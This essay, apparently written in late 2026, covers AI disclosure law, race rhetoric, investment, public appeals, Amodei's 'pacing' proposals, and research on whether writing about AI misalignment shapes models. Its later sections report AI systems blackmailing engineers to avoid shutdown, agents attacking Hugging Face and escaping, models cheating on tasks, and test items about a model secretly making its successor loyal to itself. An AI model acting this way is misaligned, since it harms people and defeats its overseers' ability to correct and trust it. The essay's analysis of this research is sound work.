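In August, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", according to a summary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In September, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The statements are compatible, because Anthropic was rating its models at the time and Hubinger was talking about AI over ten years. But a cautious lawyer might worry about seeing both quoted in a complaint, and the simplest advice would be for Hubinger to stop posting.

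Fear of liability is more likely to come from securities law than from SB 53, because the potential losses are much larger. If a frank statement has a 5% chance of bringing SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected cost is $50,000, which shouldn't silence a company with billions in revenue. If the same statement has a 1% chance of leading to a $10 billion loss in an investor lawsuit, the expected cost is $100 million. Repealing SB 53's rule wouldn't remove that risk.

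Reassurance also carries a risk under these laws. A company that says its test environments are secure can mislead people at least as badly as one that exaggerates a danger, and OpenAI is in court over reassurances, not warnings. Companies can't always stay silent either, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. The rule against misleading statements works best on these documents. A company can still fill them with phrases too vague to be false, so the state would have to insist on specific numbers and events.

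SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, doesn't seem to have deterred companies from disclosing problems. Anthropic's 186-page August report revealed that a filter meant to catch dangerous chemical and biological content had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who had doubted the value of such reports, was won over by how much alarming information Anthropic volunteered, assuming that it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". OpenAI also disclosed its 27 incidents. These disclosures don't show what either company would have published without the law. Coxon's claim that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press suggests that they hold something back for reasons other than liability.

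California's lawsuit may discourage candour more than SB 53 does. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents, and that number became one of the most damaging details in the complaint. The next company to receive a subpoena may define "incident" more narrowly or not count incidents at all.

Aviation has a partial answer to this problem. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, and everyone learns from the reports. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could protect companies that promptly report a model's escape, while leaving them liable for any harm the escape caused and for lying about it. SB 53 is a start. From January 2027, it requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the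 companies. The summaries would help researchers estimate how often models escape, but they wouldn't help a customer choose between OpenAI and Anthropic.

A narrower rule could deal with cases like Anthropic's August sentence without making anyone afraid to speak. When a company gives an outside evaluator a central estimate and says which way it might be wrong, the rule could require the company to publish both the estimate and the doubts, or to state that it is withholding them. The public would then have seen the doubts about the August figure that Anthropic shared only with METR. A competitor probably could not have used those doubts to build a better model.

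## Whether public talk changes how AI is developed

People who argue about how to discuss AI in public usually assume that the discussion affects what companies build. It might do so in four ways. Governments that keep hearing about an AI race may start one, and promises of transformative AI may attract the money to build it sooner. Warnings may lead to public pressure and new laws. AI models may also learn behaviors from what people write about them.

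### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of calling AI development a race as well as the risks of an actual race. Competitors in a hurry have reason to cut corners on safety, and countries that see each other as rivals are more likely to end up in conflict. In slides for a later talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh added that the competition could change once AGI seems imminent and people think there is room for only one winner, and listed "Beliefs matter" among the points for this stage.

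A simple game shows why they matter. Countries A and B can each develop AI carefully or rush, and the table shows what each gets.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A rushes | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A thinks B will rush with probability *p*, A expects 4(1 − *p*) from being careful and 3(1 − *p*) + *p* from rushing. Being careful is better as long as *p* is below 1/2. Suppose B intends to be careful, and A at first puts *p* at 20%. A expects 3.2 from being careful and 2.6 from rushing, so it is careful. Then speeches and newspaper advertisements about B's ambitions raise A's estimate to 70%. Now A expects 1.2 from being careful and 1.6 from rushing, so it rushes. B sees this and rushes too, because 1 is better than 0. A's officials will then think they were right about B all along, and both countries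 end up with 1 instead of 4.

Race talk can also change how much people value winning. If A's officials decide that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world forever, they may value rushing ahead of a careful rival at 5 instead of 3. Rushing is then A's best choice whatever B does, so reassurance about B's plans won't change A's choice. But the same belief should make A's officials more afraid of war, since a country about to lose forever has a strong reason to attack first.

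People disagree about whether China resembles the careful country in the example. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh called the idea of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and one of his co-authors sets out the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on getting industries to use AI. A serious state project to build AGI would require gathering the country's computing power in one place, which the government hasn't done. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do want to build AGI, but Zhipu has raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. "Fiction" therefore fits the idea of a Chinese state programme better than it fits the ambitions of Chinese companies. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing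 the U.S.–China AI Race* accepts that the competition is real but questions important parts of the story.

American technology executives and investors have used the story of a race with China to seek public money and oppose regulation. According to Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money to help OpenAI compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website carrying the claim that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

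These examples show that people used the story, but not that it changed the outcome. People have also used it to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to keep China from reaching AGI first. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, argues that America wins if the world runs on American technology, and would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to make its own chips.

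The most direct evidence that race talk can be self-fulfilling comes from a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The White House had just published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is the point in the game where A's behaviour changes B's best choice. It is only one person's remark, but Chatham House (2023) had already warned that an aggressive race posture could lead states to ignore ethical principles they would otherwise follow.

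Warnings about AI may have created competitors too. A contributor to *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* suggests that Scott Alexander's 2014 essay about competition that ruins everyone significantly influenced several leading AI companies. The evidence is thin, little more than a remark that it is "the blog post I think about most often". The founding of OpenAI is a better example, because its founders chose to compete with DeepMind partly because they feared AI.

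### Promises and the cost of building

Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that at the end of September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay such prices are betting on a company's future, so their beliefs about transformative AI affect how cheaply it can build.

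Suppose investors think a company will be worth $500 billion if AI is merely useful and $10 trillion if it transforms the economy. If they give the transformation a 5% chance, they value the company at $975 billion. At 10%, they value it at $1.45 trillion. To raise $30 billion for a data centre, the owners would have to sell about 3% of the company in the first case but only about 2% in the second. A small change in investors' beliefs therefore lets the owners give up about a third less of the company for the same money. If the data centre then produces a better model, the promise of transformation looks more credible and the next round of fundraising is easier.

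An essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is an unusually clear example of public writing leading to investment. *Situational Awareness* (2024) called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity so that America could beat China. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund with the same name, which reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Buying existing shares helps these companies build only indirectly, because higher share prices make it easier for them to raise money.

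Much of the investment would probably have come without the grander promises. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* reports that AI providers said they had more demand than they could meet, and that one OpenAI executive said prices for its models had fallen by 99% in 18 months. An investor could want a stake in a company with Anthropic's revenue without expecting a singularity. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the money depends on those promises.

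Critics suspect that warnings also attract money. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to list its risks, so the warning is poor evidence of a sales technique. The prospectus does suggest that a company can admit to such risks and still hope for an enormous valuation, so warnings alone are unlikely to make investors slow AI down.

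### Three public appeals

Campaigners have tried to slow AI development more directly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* two months later, and the Future of Life Institute organised a *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025.

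| Appeal | What it asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading company announced a pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | A US executive order and a British summit on AI safety about five months later |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | No ban, but a bill in Congress eleven months later |

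The extinction statement seems the most successful, but it was also the easiest to satisfy. Governments could treat the risk as a priority just by holding a meeting, and Altman and Amodei both signed the statement and kept developing AI.

It is also unclear how much the statement caused. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so governments would probably have done something about AI that year even without any letters. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* explains that President Biden's executive order covered much besides extinction, including privacy, discrimination and lost jobs. But O'Sullivan complains that its most forceful provisions dealt with hypothetical future systems. If so, the warnings may have influenced the order's contents more than Biden's decision to issue one. Either way, the effect was short-lived, because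 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time, and the models were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Amodei compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for research, but the letter calling for the pause also wanted companies and independent experts to use the time to agree on safety rules, with outsiders checking that companies followed them. Companies could have started on that with the models of 2023, and Amodei was asking for something similar three years later.

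### From September to December 2026

Amodei published the essay on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

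Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law might prevent this. Under his proposal, democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

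Amodei's rivals responded quickly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

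In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a law should contain five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier in general. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The race with China therefore remains part of his argument even though he wants to slow down, but he also praises the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

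Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). In November Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That is fairly close to the speed limit Amodei had proposed, even though Amodei runs an AI company whose main goal Casar wanted to ban. By early December neither proposal had become law.

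### What the warnings caused

Several moves towards caution came before the September warnings. In June Trump signed an order for the government to review powerful models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft gave the government 90 days for this, which the signed version cut to 30 after objections from the industry. A year earlier, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the administration had believed that leaving companies alone was the best way to win the race. Its change of direction also began before the July break-in, so neither the break-in nor Coxon can explain it.

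The companies' behaviour has a similar history. METR's staff were already examining Anthropic in August. OpenAI postponed the launch of its Astra model in the week before Amodei's essay came out, because it wanted stronger safeguards for a model near a critical level of hacking ability. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked in July for ways to slow development. Amodei's essay doesn't give Coxon's resignation as a reason, and its plan would have been hard to put together in the four days between the two. The resignation may have affected when he published the essay and how boldly he wrote it.

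In the appeals of 2023 and 2025, prominent people gave blunt warnings, but no leading company slowed down. In 2026, when warnings coincided with serious incidents and rapid gains in ability, companies at least made promises. This rough comparison suggests that warnings alone achieve little. It doesn't show whether incidents alone would have been enough, because the 2026 incidents followed years of warnings.

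Those warnings probably influenced how people interpreted the incident. Amodei admits that the July attack is easy to dismiss, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Someone who had never heard of losing control of AI might have seen it as a burglary with unusual software. The warnings had also produced proposals, such as outside audits and a ban on superintelligence, so politicians who suddenly wanted to act had ideas to draw on. I guess that governments and companies acted that autumn mostly because of incidents and capability gains, and that earlier talk had more influence on what they chose to do.

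There is little sign yet that development has slowed. METR's November figures showed that the leading models were still improving very fast, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that month. These models were already well into development before September, so it is too early to say that the promises failed. Amodei had also said that progress would "still seem fast".

### Who should set the terms

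Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, grants in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei is sincere but thinks the industry shouldn't shape its own regulation. Anthropic was leading the race Amodei wanted to slow, and he wasn't worried enough to delay selling its shares. Amodei wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does, which would cost competitors more than Anthropic. Karpf expects that evaluators inside AI companies, without the legal authority of bank supervisors, will end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

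Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants people to trust the industry to regulate itself. In his first essay, Amodei asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and his second essay is even harder to reconcile with Karpf's charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted convenient rules would have asked for the opposite on both points.

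But the White House accord, signed twelve days after Karpf's article, was close to what he had feared. The companies promised to regulate themselves, and Trump praised them for it. Karpf's objection is strongest as a case against letting companies set the agenda. Lawmakers who start from Amodei's five principles may spend months on how evaluators should work and never ask whether anyone should build superintelligence. Karpf points to Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the commission could do much more under existing law. Congress can use Amodei's proposals as evidence of what rules a leading company thinks it can operate under, but it can also hear from people with no financial stake in AI before writing a bill.

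Amodei's alternative to relying on law alone is a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Talk could plausibly change a company this way, because skilled researchers are scarce. Mowshowitz likes the approach but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise the practice because they think they should, which would give competitors a false impression of what researchers care about. He also thinks that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, and that its effort to stay ahead makes everyone else hurry towards superintelligence.

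### What AI models learn from writing about AI

Language models learn from huge collections of text, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about how AI might deceive people. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), the researcher Alex Turner warned of "the dark irony of creating evil AI" because people had worried about it. For example, a model trained on text about AI systems resisting shutdown might do the same when someone tells it that it is an AI.

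*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four small models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic news articles, papers and stories, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

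The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The artificial documents covered situations from the first set of questions but not the second.

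| What the model read | Questions the documents covered | Questions they didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped far more than bad ones hurt. The stories of bad behaviour raised the rate at which models chose the bad option only from 45% to 51%, and had no effect on questions the stories didn't cover. A model choosing at random would pick the bad option half the time, so both figures may partly reflect small models with no firm tendency either way. Filtering made a larger difference, but the filter removed neutral discussion and film villains along with serious warnings, so the result doesn't show how much harm the warnings did.

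Companies also train models to behave well after this first stage. When Tice and colleagues did this and told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Including descriptions of bad behaviour in the first stage may make that behaviour easier to train away later. Tice and colleagues trained most versions only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Their multiple-choice questions also don't show what a model would do with real tools.

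OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test of the same documents on a much more capable reasoning model, similar to o4-mini. One version read about good AI, one about bad AI and one about neither, before all three learned to solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. On Tice's questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the two versions that had read the extra documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, the researchers found no significant difference on average. They used only one kind of document and added it late in training, so other texts might still have an effect.

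Anthropic had more success than OpenAI. Its earlier models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) added training documents about Claude's intended principles and stories about admirable AI. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later training. Training a model on thousands of examples of resisting temptation cut its overall rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%, but examples that included ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%. Anthropic's documents may have worked better than OpenAI's because they explained a particular model's character instead of telling stories about AI in general.

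Anthropic's public account of the blackmail was less complete than its research. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues think Claude probably learned to expect such behaviour from science fiction. But they also explain that Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which hadn't prepared Claude to act as an agent, so it followed patterns from the text it had been trained on earlier. A reader who saw only the quotation would blame fiction and miss the gap in Anthropic's safety training. The success of training on stories about well-behaved AI also doesn't prove that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without addressing the original cause.

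### Whether to write less about danger

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has an obvious interest in this question. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, its members argue that later training shapes a model's behaviour much more than the text it first reads. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which Claude read fake documents saying that it cheated on tasks. Claude did cheat more, but even fairly simple training in good behaviour removed most of the effect. Their argument is weaker for situations that later training doesn't cover. One of their readers suggested that a model might then revert to characters from the text it first read, which is roughly what Kutasov and colleagues think happened with the blackmail.

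They also argue that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean", which can be roughly checked against Tice's results. The documents about badly behaved AI, totaling about 5.5 billion tokens (fragments of words), raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points. If the effect were proportional, a 3,000-word essay, or about 4,000 tokens, would raise the rate by about four millionths of a percentage point. A thousand copies across the internet would raise it by 0.004 points. The effect may not be proportional, and a text about a named model could affect that model more than its length suggests. Still, an essay would need very few human readers to do more good than harm through this effect.

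If all warnings together did turn out to matter, the companies that choose the training data would be best placed to deal with the problem. Asking everyone to stop writing about dangerous AI couldn't work, and it would leave the public less informed about a risk that might be real. A company can leave such texts out of its training data without taking them away from human readers. Someone who replied to Turner agreed that developers should experiment with removing gloomy text but denied that this was a reason not to write it.

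Filtering isn't obviously the best remedy either. Adding examples of good behavior worked much better in Tice's experiment, even with the gloomy text left in, and lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by only two to four points. Many of those examples described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it, and such examples are hard to write without mentioning the harm. Filtering makes more sense for details that a model doesn't need and could use against its developers, such as exactly how they monitor its reasoning. Safety researchers still need to read those details.
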